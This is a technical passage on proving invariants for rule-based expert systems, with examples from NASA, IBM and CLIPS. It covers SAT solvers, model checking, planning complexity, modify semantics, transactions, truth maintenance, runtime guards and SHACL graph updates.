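They also drew a graph of which recovery rules could follow one another after a failure of side A. The program takes four paths through these rules, but the graph contained eight more. Two of the extra paths arose because the program has separate facts for "side A is good" and "side A has failed", and the form of the rules does not prevent both from being present. Requiring that they never are would remove those two paths, and requiring that at most one side is suspect at a time would remove several others. Both conditions are mutual exclusions,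 like the ban on double labels, and a proof might well need them as supporting invariants. A few such conditions were enough to remove all the extra paths that did not come from the duplicated facts. This is modest evidence that finding supporting conditions is manageable, because there were only 14 rules and nobody proved the conditions.

### How typical was the prototype?

Rushby and Crow acknowledged that the prototype was only a demonstration and that nobody had tested it exhaustively. This appealed to them because it meant the prototype was likely to contain faults. The prototype also modelled a much simpler device than the real MMU, with at most one failure at a time and electronics that respond to a single command.

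They also concluded that the rule base was not AI software in any meaningful sense, although its developers had presented it as an expert system. It looks up the expected thrusters in a table and follows a fixed plan, rather than searching for a solution by rules of thumb. Their BASIC version took about 100 lines, while the corresponding 97 CLIPS rules took 1,467. The comparison somewhat favours BASIC, since they had not checked all of its behaviour, but that can't explain such a large gap.

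The failed proof therefore shows most clearly what can go wrong when developers write a step-by-step procedure as rules. The order in which rules fire may not matter in a system that only classifies things. Rushby and Crow drew a much broader conclusion, that no known technique could assure the reliability of a CLIPS program capable enough to diagnose the real MMU. One program that they called "singularly ill-suited" to CLIPS is weak evidence for this. They had some reason to think the problem was common, though, because most of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were also procedures written as rules. They advised NASA to re-examine any rule-based program intended for critical use and consider rewriting it in a conventional language.

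Knowledge-based systems often lacked an independent specification. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, report a survey of such systems at NASA, other government agencies and companies. Fewer than half the projects had any documented requirements, and the systems in use were generally less accurate or reliable than their developers and users expected.

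French and colleagues then worked directly with the team behind the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped Space Shuttle flight controllers monitor electrical faults. Their plan used Rushby's division between service and competency requirements and called for invariants and for conditions that had to be true before and after each task. When their six to eight months with the projects ended, the team had drafts of its requirements and design but had not begun formal testing. The team had shown great interest in the approach, but as far as French and colleagues could tell, it did not follow the plan afterwards as closely as they had hoped.

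## How much of the proof can a machine do?

Rushby and Crow studied the MMU rules largely by hand, and the proofs about tracks were also short enough to do on paper. For a rule base with hundreds of rules, an engineer wants a program to do the work. A program can usually check whether a given condition is inductive with little computation, but deciding whether a condition is true in every reachable state can take a huge amount. Finding the supporting conditions for a proof is partly guesswork, although programs can do much of the guessing.

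### Checking single steps with a solver

A condition I fails to be inductive if some rule can turn a working memory that satisfies I into one that doesn't. A program can search for such a counterexample with a SAT solver. This tool takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. For rule k, the formula is

I(W) and applicable(k, θ, W) and not I((W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ).

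Take R2 and a single arbitrary track, with one variable for the presence of each fact. R2 requires "fast" and the absence of "plane", and it adds "plane". The track then has two labels exactly if it already had "ship", so the formula becomes

not (ship and plane) and fast and not plane and ship.

The solver returns "fast" and "ship" as true and "plane" as false. These values describe {fast(7), ship(7)}, the working memory that was the counterexample for R2 in the proof by hand. R2b also requires the absence of "ship", so its formula contains both "ship" and "not ship". The solver finds that no values satisfy it, which completes the check for R2b.

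The engineer needs one such formula for each rule and each kind of input. Solving these formulas is an NP-complete problem. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but with every known method, the time needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Formulas from real rule bases seem to be much easier to solve.

The evidence comes from IBM's System Automation, whose rules decide when to start and stop applications on clusters of mainframes. Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues (2002), in *Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system*, looked for endless loops rather than broken invariants, but their formulas also ask whether some state permits a particular short sequence of firings. Lumpp, Schneider and colleagues (2004), in *Loop detection in rule-based expert systems*, IBM's patent application for the method,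 give a simple example with two rules:

- temperature above 30 °C ⇒ set the window to open
- raining ⇒ set the window to closed

On a hot, rainy day, the first rule opens the window and the second closes it, in an endless loop. To find this loop, the solver looks for a state in which the window is closed, the first rule applies, and the second rule applies once the window is open.

Sinz and colleagues examined 41 of the software's few hundred rules, the ones that set the overall status of an application or other resource. The status has seven possible values, and each of the 21 pairs of values needed its own formula to rule out switching back and forth between them. Each formula had 72 variables, and the solver took less than a second on each.

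Seven of the 21 formulas had solutions, but most of these involved combinations of external readings that never occur in practice. After IBM's experts listed the impossible combinations, three loops remained. All three occurred on a test system, and the developers corrected the rules. Professional testing and code reviews had missed the loops in a version close to shipment, though Sinz and colleagues concede that they were arguably unlikely to occur in use.

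The experts' list of impossible combinations served the same purpose as J, the supporting condition for the track rules with "air". Unlike J, the list was accepted on the experts' word without a proof, so a mistake in it could have hidden a real loop.

Even a correct alarm needs interpretation. For one of the loops, the solver produced 301 solutions, each with values for all 72 variables. The researchers therefore used binary decision diagrams, which represent all solutions of a formula in one graph, and removed every variable that did not appear in the two rules involved. This left a single case, with six settings, that an engineer can act on. In that case, the status alternated between "Degraded" and "Problem".

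The corrected version had no loops of two firings among these 41 rules, but the study did not cover longer loops. A loop can be as long as the number of states. Sinz and colleagues mention an m-bit counter whose only loop passes through all 2ᵐ states.

### Searching the reachable states

A model checker tests a condition in every reachable state and doesn't need the condition to be inductive. In its simplest form, it works like this:

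1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take the next state from the list and compute every state that a single step can produce from it.
3. For each new state, record the step that led there, test the condition and add the state to the list.
4. Stop when the condition fails or the list is empty.

For R1 to R3, with a track that starts slow and can only speed up, the search proceeds as follows.

| Steps from start | New state | Last step |
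|---|---|---|
| 0 | {slow(7)} | None |
| 1 | {slow(7), ship(7)} | R1 |
| 1 | {fast(7)} | Sensor |
| 2 | {fast(7), ship(7)} | Sensor |
| 2 | {fast(7), plane(7)} | R2 |
| 3 | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)} | R2 |

The last state violates the ban on double labels. The model checker follows its records back to the start and returns "R1, sensor, R2", the run that gave track 7 its second label. No shorter run violates the ban, because the search tries all shorter runs first. An engineer can replay this run, whereas a solver's counterexample may start from a state that no run produces.

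If the list becomes empty and no visited state violates the condition, the condition is an invariant. For the version with "air", this happens after six states. The search never visits {slow(7), plane(7)}, the state that blocked the inductive proof, so nobody has to invent J.

The number of states limits exhaustive checking. According to the patent application, 25 true-or-false variables allow over 33 million combinations. With 40 independent facts there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million states per second, visiting them all would take about 13 days. Every further fact doubles the time, so 60 facts would take more than 36,000 years.

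A search with ten tracks also doesn't directly prove anything about eleven. For the track rules, a search with one track is enough, because each rule involves only one track. If a track had two labels, deleting all the steps that concern other tracks would leave a one-track run with the same violation. This argument fails if a rule compares tracks.

Symbolic model checkers calculate with formulas that describe many states at once instead of listing states one by one, so they can sometimes handle enormous numbers of states. With 40 possible facts, for example, the formula "fast(7)" describes every state in which that fact is true, which is half of all combinations.

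NASA used both kinds of search on the Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space One probe for two days in 1999. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes the work. In 1997, a team at NASA Ames applied the model checker Spin to parts of the Remote Agent's executive, the component that turned plans into commands. They found five concurrency bugs, in which parts of the program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The verification took less than a week, but first someone had to build a model from the program's code by hand, which took about a month and a half.

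The Remote Agent froze when it took control of the probe. Two parts of its executive were each waiting for the other, a deadlock that a year of extensive testing had never triggered. Engineers restarted the Remote Agent two days later, and it met all its objectives. The bug was of the same kind as one of the five that Spin had found, but it was in a part of the executive that the model did not cover. This is good evidence both that a search can find faults that testing misses and that a proof about one part of a program reveals little about the rest.

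The Remote Agent's diagnosis component, Livingstone, was closer to a knowledge-based system. It used an explicit model of the spacecraft, which listed each component's normal and faulty modes, how commands changed those modes and how the modes affected the sensors. Charles Pecheur and Reid Simmons wrote a program that translates such models into the input language of SMV, a symbolic model checker, and translates the results back. Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used it on a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, yet SMV checked it in less than a minute, partly because every state was within three steps of the start. The number of states alone is a poor guide to how long a symbolic search will take.

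The developers could check, for instance, that no two transitions in the model conflicted and that the flow of material was conserved. These checks cover the model of the plant, so they don't show that Livingstone's diagnoses are right.

Menzies and Pecheur divide the work of model checking into writing the model, running the search, and rewriting the model when the search takes too long. For the executive, writing the model took far more effort than running the search. The Livingstone translator removed most of the writing effort because the knowledge was already in an explicit form. Menzies and Pecheur also argue that models in AI systems tend to be small enough for a model checker, since the AI system's own reasoning would otherwise be too slow. This is plausible for diagnosis and planning, but less convincing for a forward-chaining rule base, where the engine follows only one run and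 can work quickly even if there are far too many possible runs to search.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have applied model checking to belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep explicit beliefs and goals and use them to choose actions. The properties they check can refer directly to an agent's beliefs. The ban on double labels would become "the agent never believes both ship(7) and plane(7)", a condition on the agent's internal state much like the one on working memory. As with the track rules, the result covers only the inputs that the model allows.

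### How hard is the general problem?

Checking whether a rule base can break an invariant amounts to checking whether a plan exists. In AI planning, an operator has preconditions and effects, much like a rule's conditions and actions, and a planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from an initial state to a goal. If the goal is "ship(7) and plane(7)", a plan is a run that gives track 7 both labels. The planner can use any applicable operator, so this corresponds to weak verification.

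Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied this problem for a finite set of facts without variables and showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

A program can check whether state T is reachable from state S within N steps using surprisingly little memory. It tries every possible halfway state M, checking whether M is reachable from S within N/2 steps and T from M within N/2 steps. It checks each half in the same way. With 40 facts, a shortest run has at most 2⁴⁰ steps, so 40 halvings are enough. The program stores only one halfway state per halving, about 200 bytes in all, but it may try a trillion halfway states at each level, so the method is hopeless in practice.

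Bylander showed that the problem is this hard by translating the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into operators. A rule base can therefore simulate any computation that fits into a limited memory, and a general checker must be able to handle every such computation.

One might hope that short, simple rules are easier to check. The table gives some of Bylander's results.

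| What operators may contain | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Two positive conditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of conditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of conditions, any number of additions, no removals | NP-complete |
| Positive conditions and additions only | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Any number of positive conditions, one effect | Solvable in polynomial time |

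"Polynomial time" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. R2a has two positive conditions, "fast" and "ship", and two effects, removing "ship" and adding "plane". Rules of that size are enough to give the problem its full difficulty.

Checking an invariant is much harder when rules can remove facts. If rules can only add facts, a run with 40 possible facts needs at most 40 useful firings, so a short run is enough to demonstrate any violation. Negated conditions still make violations harder to find, because adding one fact may block a rule that the run needs later. Without removals or negated conditions, a program can fire rules until no new facts appear, which is how one computes the set C(E) from earlier.

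Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) lowered the threshold further in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. They report that two conditions and one effect are enough for PSPACE-completeness, contrary to Bylander's conjecture. The exact difficulty for one condition and one effect is still unknown. They used a SAT solver to find how many steps from the start a reachable state can be in such systems. The maximum is 29 steps with five facts and 39 with six. The six-fact calculation took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven facts, they found a state 50 steps away but could not prove that none is farther.

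Limits like these would be useful to a checker. With five facts and rules of this form, a search of every run of up to 29 steps covers every reachable state. For larger rules, the limit can grow exponentially with the number of facts, and a search that stops early proves only that no violation occurs within the steps it covered.

These results describe the worst case. SMV took only a minute on the propellant model, which shows that a large system can be easy to check. But the results imply that no tool is likely to be fast on every rule base, even if each rule is short. They also explain the appeal of inductive proofs, which consider only one step at a time.

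The problem gets harder if rules can keep creating new objects. Bylander reports Chapman's proof that planning is undecidable when operators can introduce new constants without limit, so no program can give the right answer in every case. According to a later result by Erol and colleagues, this happens only if the number of constants is infinite. A radar system that gives every new track a new number can create unlimited constants in theory, although its computer's memory imposes a limit. Undecidability does not rule out proofs about particular rule bases, such as the proof for the corrected track rules.

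### Three rules for a shop

Numbers can also make the set of states infinite, even in a tiny rule base. Ksystra, Triantafyllou and Stefaneas (2014), in *On Verifying Reactive Rules Using Rewriting Logic*, give an example with three rules for an online shop:

- a gold customer whose cart is worth at least 2,000 gets 10 more points of discount;
- a platinum customer whose cart is worth at least 1,000 gets 15 more points;
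- a gold customer aged 60 or over becomes a platinum customer.

They wrote these rules in CafeOBJ, a specification language whose software can search for states and help with proofs. For a 50-year-old gold customer with a cart worth 2,000, a search for a final state never ended, because the first rule kept applying and the discount grew without limit. After they capped the discount at 100, the search ended. But for a 60-year-old gold customer with the same cart, the search found two possible final discounts, 90 and 95, depending on when the upgrade rule fired.

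They then proved the invariant that no platinum customer is under 60, and all the inductive checks succeeded. They recommend searching for a violation first, since a search is good at finding short counterexamples, and attempting an inductive proof if the search finds none.

A person still had to choose the cases. The published check of the first rule leaves only the customer's age open and fixes the cart's value at 2,000 and the discount at zero, so it does not cover a cart worth 3,000. The conclusion still holds because the invariant involves neither the cart nor the discount, but such an omission could matter in a larger rule base. Ksystra and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget cases or lemmas. They left applying the method to a real system for future work, so the example gives little indication of how much human effort a large rule base would need.

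### Finding the supporting conditions

Planning programs often compute pairs of facts that can never be true together, because this lets them discard impossible goals early. The same calculation can find supporting invariants. It keeps track of pairs of facts rather than whole states:

1. Replace each "not" condition with a fact of its own. "Not plane(t)" becomes no-plane(t), and a rule that adds plane(t) also removes no-plane(t), and vice versa.
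2. Mark every pair of facts that are both present at the start as possible.
3. Find a rule whose conditions have all appeared and are all possible together, taken two at a time.
4. Mark every pair of facts that this rule adds. Also mark each added fact together with any other fact q, provided that the rule does not remove q and that q is possible alongside each of the rule's conditions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing new is marked.

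Two facts can never be in working memory together if their pair is still unmarked. Otherwise, some firing would have brought them together for the first time, and step 4 would have marked the pair.

For the version with "air", each track has eight facts, which are the two speeds, the three labels and their three absences. They form 28 pairs. If the track starts slow and unlabelled and its speed can change in both directions, the program marks 20 pairs. Four of the other eight are trivial, such as "slow" with "fast" or "plane" with "no-plane". The remaining four are:

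- "ship" with "plane";
- "plane" with "no-air";
- "ship" with "air";
- "air" with "no-plane".

The first is the requirement itself. The second is J, the supporting condition that every track labelled "plane" also has "air". The program found both J and the proof without a hint. R1 could add "ship" to a track labelled "plane" only if that track could also have "no-air". But the rules that add "plane" remove "no-air", and no rule restores it.

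The troublesome landing rule does restore it, because retracting "air" adds "no-air". The program then marks "plane" with "no-air", and R1 then marks "ship" with "plane". The program correctly no longer excludes the double label.

Tracking pairs takes little computation because 40 facts form only 780 pairs, compared with 1.1 trillion possible states. It never misses a real violation, but it can raise false alarms. For example, a rule may have three conditions, any two of which can be true together but never all three. The program will treat this rule as able to fire and may mark pairs that never occur. Tracking triples is more precise, and 40 facts form 9,880 of them. Tracking ever larger groups eventually amounts to a full search of the states, while tracking only single facts is roughly the calculation of C(E).

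Pairs can only yield conditions of the form "never both". To find other kinds, a program can start with a long list of candidate conditions and remove those that fail. It first removes any candidate that is false at the start. It then assumes all the remaining candidates are true and uses a solver to check whether any step can make one of them false. If so, it removes that candidate and checks the others again, because their checks may have relied on it. The list only gets shorter, so the process ends, and the surviving conditions are inductive when taken together.

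Suppose the list for the version with "air" has three candidates: the ban on double labels, J, and "every ship is slow". The method drops the third because it fails when a ship speeds up, and keeps the other two. Without J on the list, the method would also drop the ban, even though the ban is true. The method therefore needs good candidates, which may come from templates, an engineer, or failed checks, as J did earlier.

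Suggested invariants may also come from a language model. A bad suggestion wastes some solver time, but it can't make a false invariant pass as long as the solver has the right rules and the right requirement. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no such protection. Edelkamp and colleagues include a proof attempt generated by a language model for the case of one condition and one effect, but they still describe that case as open. A suggested invariant for a rule base is much easier to judge, because the solver can check it rule by rule. A person still needs to check the requirement itself. If a language model rewrites "no track has two labels" as "no slow track has two labels", the solver may well prove the new version even though fast tracks could still have two labels.

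## What does it take to prevent even a momentary violation?

R3 removes track 7's second label one step after R2 adds it, so the double label may look harmless. It does harm if another rule reacts to the two labels before R3 fires. Suppose that a developer adds such a rule to R1 to R3:

- R4: ship(t), plane(t) ⇒ assert merged(t)

The developer uses merged(t) to record that the radar has merged two objects, a ship and a plane flying over it, into one track. Track 7 is a single object, so merged(7) would be false. After R2 fires, R3 and R4 are both applicable, and the result depends on which fires first.

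| Firing | If R3 goes first | If R4 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)} | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)} |
| Next | {fast(7), plane(7)} | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7), merged(7)} |
| Next | None | {fast(7), plane(7), merged(7)} |

If R4 fires first, R3 still removes ship(7), but no rule removes merged(7). The double label is gone after two firings, while the false conclusion stays permanently, along with anything other rules derive from it.

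The usual conflict-resolution criteria don't distinguish R3 from R4. The two rules have identical conditions, so they match the same facts with the same time tags and have the same number of tests. In OPS5, both LEX and MEA would choose between them arbitrarily.

Giving R3 a higher salience prevents merged(7), but, as with R3a, correctness then depends on the engine and on nobody changing the priority. It also stops R4 from ever firing, because R3 removes ship(t) first whenever R4 could fire, so a ship and a plane that really have merged would go unrecorded. No priority can get both cases right, because the same double label can come from two merged objects or from one object that changed speed.

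If a developer marks a rule's conditions as "logical", CLIPS removes the rule's conclusion when those conditions stop holding. In *CLIPS Tutorial 5*, a rule warns of cardiac risk for smokers whose weight exceeds 100. When a smoker's weight drops to 80, the warning disappears only if the conditions are marked as logical. Similarly, if R4's conditions were logical, removing ship(7) would also remove merged(7). The engine needs extra memory and time to track these dependencies, and it can't take back anything that has left working memory, such as a message to an operator.

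### How long is a step?

Whether a breach occurs at all depends on which moments count as states. There are at least three possible steps:

- one rule firing, so that only the contents of working memory between firings count, as in Rushby and Crow's model;
- one action, so that the contents after each assert or retract within a firing count too;
- one read, so that whatever another process pieces together as it reads facts one at a time also counts.

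The table compares the first two for a track that changes from "ship" to "plane".

| How the track changes | Labels between firings | Labels between actions |
|---|---|---|
| R2 adds "plane", and R3 later removes "ship" | Both | Both |
| One rule asserts "plane", then retracts "ship" | Always one | Both |
| One rule retracts "ship", then asserts "plane" (as R2a does) | Always one | None |

Smaller steps can only add states. A condition that holds after every action therefore holds after every firing, but the reverse may fail, as the second row shows. If rule k has m actions and Wⱼ is the working memory after the first j of them, the proof obligation becomes

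I(W) and applicable(k, θ, W) ⇒ I(Wⱼ) for every j from 1 to m.

A rule with five actions then needs five checks instead of one.

If labels are separate facts, relabeling a track always breaks the stronger requirement that a classified track has exactly one label after every action. The first action either adds the new label, which leaves the track with two, or removes the old one, which leaves it with none.

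W3C's *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012), a standard for exchanging rules between engines, treats every assert and retract as a separate transition. In one example, a shopping cart's value changes from 500 to 450. The first action removes the old value and the second adds the new one, so the cart has no value in between. The standard also has a Modify action that replaces the value with one command, but it defines Modify as a compound of the same two actions.

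The states between the actions of a single firing matter because of refractoriness and recency, even though no rule can fire in them. According to De Sainte Marie (2010), the group that wrote the standard agreed that both must take account of the state after every atomic action, since all the engines they wanted to cover worked that way. Suppose a rule alerts the operator to each plane. If another rule retracts plane(7) and asserts it again in one firing, working memory has the same facts before and after, but plane(7) counts as new and the operator gets a second alert.

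A separate process that reads the labels one at a time can still mix facts from before and after a change, as the reporting program did when it listed track 7 as both a ship and a plane. It can also find no label if it checks for plane(7) before the change and ship(7) afterwards. The process needs a snapshot, a copy of all the relevant facts at one moment, so the engine must either pause while the facts are copied or keep old versions of them.

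### How CLIPS modifies a fact

CLIPS developers can record a track as one structured fact with named slots, such as (track (number 7) (class ship)), and use the modify command to change the class. In the source code of version 6.40, available as Docs.rs' *clips-sys 0.4.0*, the command works as follows:

1. Compare the new values with the old ones, and stop if nothing would change.
2. Call any functions that developers have registered to monitor modifications, passing them the old fact.
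3. Retract the fact.
4. Put in the new values.
5. Assert the fact again under the same index number.
6. Call the monitoring functions again, passing them the new fact.

Track 7 therefore has no record between steps 3 and 5. The command never creates a second record, because it restores the same fact with a different class. When a rule uses modify, no other rule can fire between those steps, and the monitoring functions run only before and after the interval. The release notes for version 6.4.2, which Riley published in *CLIPS Rule Based Programming Language / News* in January 2025, list no change to modify.

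Step 1 is a fairly recent addition. In *calling random somehow ends the execution*, Wu (2025) describes a rule that repeatedly added a random number between −3 and 3 to a value, then stopped unexpectedly. The random number was 0, which left the value unchanged, and according to the reference manual, modify does nothing if all the values stay the same. The CLIPS support team confirmed that earlier versions would have retracted and asserted the fact anyway.

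In another of Wu's experiments, the gap affected whether a run ended. A rule kept increasing a value until it reached the computer's representation of infinity, after which further increases changed nothing. The run ended there when the rule used modify, but with a separate retract and assert the rule kept firing, because each firing removed the matched fact and then asserted an equal one.

The gap can also remove a true conclusion. In *A few remarks about Clips70x* (2024), a discussion of the unfinished version 7, the support team shows a rule with a logical condition that marks a point as lying on the x-axis if its y-coordinate is 0. When modify changes only the x-coordinate, the point is still on the axis, but CLIPS deletes the conclusion because the fact supporting it briefly disappears. The rule has to fire again to restore the conclusion.

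Version 7 is to have a second command, "update", which affects only conditions that mention a changed slot, so the conclusion remains. But "update" can also leave an outdated conclusion in place. The user who started the discussion tried a rule that also recorded the point's position on the axis, with only the condition on the y-coordinate marked as logical. After an update moved the point from 3 to 4 and the rule fired again, working memory contained both positions for the same point, which is much the same fault as track 7's double label.

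Mark Proctor, who worked on the Drools engine, wrote to the W3C group that Drools, CLIPS and the rule engine Jess all modify a fact by retracting all of it and asserting it again. In another message, Proctor called the choice between this and a single change "an implementation detail". That seems right for an invariant that only has to hold between rule firings, but it is less convincing for what happens next, since the gap between retracting and asserting the fact can delete a conclusion or let a rule fire again.

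Even if each record has only one class slot, CLIPS can hold two records for the same track. It rejects two values in a slot meant for one and ignores an exact copy of an existing fact, but it accepts both a "ship" record and a "plane" record for track 7 because they are different facts. Both can exist at once if a rule asserts the new record before retracting the old one, or if the sensor program adds a record for a track that already has one. The duplicate command, described in *Duplicating Template Facts*, can also create a second record, because it makes an altered copy of a fact and leaves the original in place.

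The requirement is now that each track number has at most one record. This is easy to prove if only the new-track step can create a record, that step first checks that the number is unused, and every rule that changes the class does so with `modify`.

### One value, or one replacement

Once each track has at most one record, a single class value makes a double label impossible to store. It also protects a process that reads only the class, because one value can't combine two states. However, every rule that mentions the labels has to change, and tracks without a label need a value such as "unknown". Merged tracks are harder to handle, because if a ship and a plane have become one track, neither value is right and there is no double label to trigger R4. The developer would have to record the evidence for two objects separately.

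A single value can still be out of date, so under this design too, track 7 is a fast ship between the sensor's reading and the next firing.

Alternatively, the developer can keep separate labels and replace one with the other in a single firing, as R2a does. This requires fewer changes, but every rule that adds a label must remove the other one, including rules added later. It also works only if nothing reads working memory during a firing.

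The W3C group discussed whether its standard should have an indivisible replacement. Hallmark (2008) quotes Adrian Paschke's objection that a retract followed by an assert can't simulate an update, because the retraction might trigger a rule with a negated condition. For example, when a track's label changes from "ship" to "plane", a rule that reports every unlabelled track might react after "ship" is removed and before "plane" is added. De Sainte Marie (2009) proposed an extension in *AtomicModify* that makes the whole replacement one transaction, but the 2012 text of the standard still defines Modify as a compound action.

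CLIPS offers some protection for objects, which it stores separately from facts. *Modifying Instances* explains that the modify-instance function delays rule matching until all slot changes are complete. This helps when several slots must agree, such as a track's class and its expected speed range, because no rule can match an object with the new class and the old range.

### Checking now or at the end

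Some changes take more than one rule firing. A transaction groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none do, and other processes ideally see only the result. Databases have long used transactions, and SQL, the standard database language, lets designers choose when to check a constraint. The database checks an immediate constraint after each statement and a deferred one when the transaction commits, which makes its changes permanent. If a deferred check fails, the database undoes the whole transaction.

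The track-fusion system shows why deferral is useful. Suppose one table lists sensor tracks, each referring to its system track, and another lists system tracks, each referring to one of its sensor tracks. An ordinary insert statement adds rows to only one table, so the first record inserted refers to one that doesn't exist yet. Immediate constraints would reject that first record. With deferred constraints, a program can insert both records and then commit.

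Even an immediate constraint can be violated briefly while a statement runs. If one statement adds 1 to every track number, track 7 may become 8 before the old track 8 becomes 9. The SQL standard requires the uniqueness check to come at the end of the statement, when the numbers are distinct again. The PostgreSQL database checks ordinary uniqueness constraints row by row, so it can reject the same statement.

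In a rule base, an immediate check would test working memory after every firing, and a deferred check would test it only once no rule is applicable. R1 to R3 pass the deferred check because R3 always removes the second label before that point. If the firings form one transaction, no outside process ever reads both labels.

But rules inside the transaction can still act on them. If R4 fires before R3, working memory contains {fast(7), plane(7), merged(7)} at the end. The ban on double labels holds, so the transaction commits and makes the false conclusion permanent. Deferral is safe only if no rule draws a lasting conclusion from the temporary state, or if the check at the end also catches such conclusions. Checking merged(7) would require knowing whether track 7 really was two objects, which can't be determined from the remaining facts.

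Transactions also take time and memory. The system must keep the old state until the commit, and readers either wait or get older information. During a long transaction, a radar display could still show the label "ship" well after the track has sped up.

### Keeping both hypotheses

Forbidding the pair forces the system to choose one label. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, published in 1986, lets it keep both labels in separate contexts. Each context contains a set of assumptions and everything that follows from them. For every fact, the truth maintenance system stores the smallest sets of assumptions that support it, much as KB-Reducer lists the inputs that lead to each conclusion.

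Suppose that the system has two assumptions about track 7: a, that the slow reading is right, and b, that the fast reading is right. The facts then depend on them as follows:

- {a} supports ship(7);
- {b} supports plane(7);
- {a, b} would support merged(7) through R4.

The engineer declares ship(7) and plane(7) incompatible. The system then marks {a, b} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction, and rules out every larger set that contains it. This leaves merged(7) without support whether R4 fired before or after the system found the contradiction, so the outcome no longer depends on the order in which R3 and R4 fire.

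Both labels may be in memory at the same time, so the original ban fails if one applies it to the whole memory. The requirement becomes

not (ship(t) ∈ C(E) and plane(t) ∈ C(E)) for every permitted set of assumptions E,

where C(E), as before, contains E and everything that the rules can add to it.

Separate contexts are useful while the evidence is unclear. If the fast reading turns out to be a sensor error, the system can return to the context that contains a, where it can use ship(7) without deriving it again. Forbidding the pair is simpler and gives every part of the system the same label, but it discards the alternative.

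The main drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially in the worst case, as it does for KB-Reducer. The basic method also doesn't handle negated conditions such as R1's "not plane(t)", because it works only if adding an assumption never removes a conclusion.

The system must also choose a context before it acts. If the display uses the context with ship(7) while a warning program uses the one with plane(7), the system treats track 7 as both a ship and a plane, even though each context is consistent. Contexts therefore suit diagnosis and planning, where the system compares possibilities. If other programs act on a label as soon as it appears, it is safer to forbid the pair.

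### What should a guard do?

A runtime guard is a program that checks each proposed change to working memory before it takes effect. If every change has to pass through the guard, including labels that an operator types in, no double label can enter working memory, whatever the rules contain. The guard checks the actual state, so it doesn't need a supporting condition such as J. To enforce the ban on double labels, it only has to look up one track, which takes little computation.

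Deciding how to respond to a forbidden change is harder. The table shows four responses when R2 would add plane(7) to {fast(7), ship(7)}.

| Response | Working memory afterwards | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the change | {fast(7), ship(7)} | The label is out of date |
| Roll back to before the new reading | {slow(7), ship(7)} | The speed is out of date as well |
| Repair the state | {fast(7), plane(7)} | The guard must know which label to keep |
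| Accept the change and raise an alarm | {fast(7), ship(7), plane(7)} | R4 can still fire |

Rejection satisfies the invariant but makes the reports worse. Without the guard, R3 would have removed ship(7), and the system would have reported a plane. But R3 needs both labels, so the guard keeps it from ever becoming applicable, and the system keeps reporting a ship. If the engine counts the rejected firing as done, refractoriness stops R2 from trying again. Otherwise, R2 may keep trying forever.

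The guard should also reject the whole firing, not only the offending action. Suppose a rule asserts both plane(t) and air(t). If the guard blocks only plane(7), track 7 ends up labelled as a ship in the air.

Undoing a firing requires a record of the earlier state. RuleWorks' *Rules' Right-Hand Sides* lists an action that saves working memory and the conflict set, which is the list of rule matches waiting to fire, for later restoration. Without both, the engine could lose the record of which rules have already fired. But the restored engine may select the same rule again, and restoring a state can't recall a message the system has sent or slow down a real aircraft.

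Repair gives the best result here, since it does in one change what R2a would do. It is riskier when the correct repair is uncertain. A guard that always keeps the newest label will keep the wrong one if an old sensor message arrives late. The choice of label is also part of the knowledge about radar, and putting it in the guard hides it from people who read only the rules.

An alarm alone does not prevent a violation, but it is useful in testing, especially if it saves the working memory and the last few rule firings before R3 removes the evidence.

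The check and the change must form one indivisible step. Suppose track 7 has no label, and one process tries to add "ship" while another tries to add "plane". If the guard checks both additions before either is written, it finds no conflict, and the track ends up with both labels. A lock on the track prevents this by making the second process wait until the first has finished.

When repair is too uncertain, a guard can reject the firing and mark the track's label as doubtful. The stale label "ship" stays in working memory, but other rules can test for the mark before they act on the label, and the operator can see that the label needs attention.

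## Can such invariants be written for present-day AI systems?

An invariant needs a list of facts to refer to and a list of every way those facts can change. A knowledge graph provides both. A language-model agent can provide both for its stored records, but not for the free text that the model reads and writes. A trained network on its own contains only numbers, so somebody first has to establish which numbers represent a fact.

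### Knowledge graphs that change

In RDF, the standard format for knowledge graphs, a graph is a finite set of facts. Ship(7) puts track 7 in a class, and joined(3, 7) links two things. A graph is therefore much like working memory. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, has been the W3C's standard for conditions on such graphs since 2017. A SHACL specification consists of constraints, which define "shapes", and targets, which pick out the nodes that must have them. The ban on double labels might read

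LabelShape ↔ ¬(Ship ∧ Plane), with every member of the class Track as a target.

Ordinary SHACL tools check one graph at one moment and have to start again after every update. Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2025), in *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)*, ask instead whether an update is safe for every graph. An update α preserves a specification S if

G satisfies S ⇒ the result of applying α to G satisfies S,

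for every graph G and every choice of values for α's variables. This is Rushby and Crow's second proof obligation with an update in place of a rule firing. If the starting graph satisfies S and every permitted update preserves it, S is an invariant.

In one example, a hospital requires every address to have a city and a house number, then decides to delete its patients' house numbers for privacy reasons. The check shows that this update breaks the requirement. It does not read any patient records, which matters when another organisation holds the data.

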